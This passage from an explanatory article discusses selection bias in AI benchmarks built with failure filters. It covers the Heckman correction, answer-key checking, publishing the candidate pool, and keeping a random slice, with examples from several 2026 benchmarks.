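Here f(x) is the average outcome in the pool for items with properties x, ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded causes of selection and those of the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome's unexplained part. The regression estimates ρ × σ and removes its contribution. Items with a lower chance of selection need a larger correction, because λ rises from 0.195 for an item with a 90% chance to 1.755 for an item with a 10% chance.

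To estimate ρ × σ reliably, researchers need a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Suppose a builder splits a pool in half at random, then applies a lenient filter that keeps 90% of one half and a strict filter that keeps 10% of the other. A new model averages 69.0% on the items that pass the lenient filter and 61.2% on those that pass the strict one. The two halves were alike before filtering, so the 7.8-point gap comes from selection. Dividing the gap by the difference in λ, 1.56, gives 5 points per unit of λ. Adding 5 × 0.195 to the first score and 5 × 1.755 to the second gives an estimated score of about 70% on the whole pool in both cases.

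Without such a variable, the correction depends entirely on assuming that the unrecorded causes follow a joint normal distribution. This assumption is hard to defend for model scores, which must lie between 0% and 100%.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how much this extra variable matters on simulated data with ρ set to 0.9. Each method gave ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. Among cases with a low chance of selection, the ranges from ordinary neural networks contained it 64% of the time. Weighting reached only 43%, although Howe supplied the exact selection probabilities given the recorded variables. The two-step correction reached 89% with the extra variable and 40% without it. Another version of the correction reached 85% without the variable, but only because its ranges were very wide, and its average prediction was still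 far off.

Howe also applied Heckman's model to public tables of benchmark results, where researchers choose which datasets to report. No variable in the tables affected reporting without also affecting the results, and 8 of 13 fits broke down by estimating a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Howe suggests that page limits at conferences and journals, or the release dates of datasets, might serve as the missing variable.

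A correction that fits the selected data well can still be badly wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a statistical model that matched users' feedback closely, but its estimate of the responses' true quality was off by 26 percentage points. The paper recommends testing corrections on synthetic data where the true quality is known.

### Checking keys before filtering

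Griffith and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot prove that any method has removed collider bias, and that the best protection is a better sampling plan. Dataset builders control the filter, so they can follow this advice more easily than most epidemiologists can.

One precaution is to check the answer keys before running the filter. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images. Five annotators compared the questions and answer keys with the original exams, which produced a pool of 68,214 questions. The team then ran four models in turn and removed every question that a model answered correctly, leaving 3,466. According to Lee and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam instead checked difficulty before expert review.

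When a filter keeps only 5% of the pool, the checks have to be very accurate. If 0.5% of the keys were still wrong and the models failed 90% of those questions, then by Guo's identity about 9% of the keys in the retained set would be wrong. The annotators also compared the keys with the official ones, so they would not have caught the examiners' own mistakes.

Checking only the failures reduces the number of items to review from 10,000 to 2,355 in the main example, and equally careful reviewers would leave the same number of wrong keys in the retained set. But reviewers who know that a model failed every item may judge the keys differently. And if they correct a key instead of deleting the item, the builder has to run the filter again, because the filter model's answer may match the corrected key.

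Guo recommends that builders run their filter on a relabelled dataset, check the items that pass, and publish the error rate. Guo's planned audit tool will also estimate this rate from the curve described earlier, with a range of ±4 points. Because the curve was much less accurate on new image collections, a builder with a new collection would still need to label a sample of the items that pass.

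### Publishing the pool and the filter rule

If builders publish the candidate pool and the selection rule, others can estimate selection probabilities or rerun the filter. Builders who can't release the rejected items can at least publish counts. Lee and colleagues report how many questions remained after each model, and *APEX-Accounting* gives its exact selection rule. *PhysAlign* (2026), a physics benchmark, accounts for all 5,594 candidate questions, including 1,089 that its automated screening could not settle. Human reviewers approved all 1,089 after revisions, but the reported results exclude them. The paper states that its results describe only the retained tasks.

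Lee and colleagues also compared the text of the retained questions with that of the pool and found similar distributions, but this does not rule out collider bias.

Builders who have only the retained items are limited in what they can check later. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, used five models to choose its items. To see whether this had put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, the builders rescored them on the items that had fooled at least two of the other four models. The average score changed by −0.014. The same check for Google gave a change of +0.022. Both changes are smaller than the random error in a single model's score. But *M-GATE* notes that this check uses only items already in the benchmark, so it cannot show what a different set of models would have selected from the full pool.

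Some builders avoid failure filters. *Plan-Bench* (2026), a test of visual planning, used quality checks to cut 2,580 candidates to 699 before evaluating any model. Quality checks can also cause collider bias if two properties affect whether an item passes, but they do not favor items that a particular model fails.

### Keeping a random slice

A builder who wants a hard benchmark can also set aside a random sample of the pool before filtering. Every item then has a known chance of selection, so the sample can support all the weighting methods above. The sample also gives a direct estimate of a model's score on the pool. With 500 items, the 95% margin of error is at most about 4.4 percentage points. Reviewers can check 500 answer keys with far less work than 10,000. Developers can report the score on the sample next to the score on the hard set.

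OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.6 when it reported estimates from a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations as well as results on its deliberately difficult Production Benchmarks. *RealClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks from real developers' sessions, also drew its sample before the final quality filter. It cleaned 76,155 sessions down to 40,713 and took candidate tasks from those, so that later filtering "cannot silently redefine the target distribution". The final review still rejected 133 of the 414 candidates, which could have changed the mix of tasks, but sampling first makes it possible to compare the rejected tasks with the 281 that were kept.
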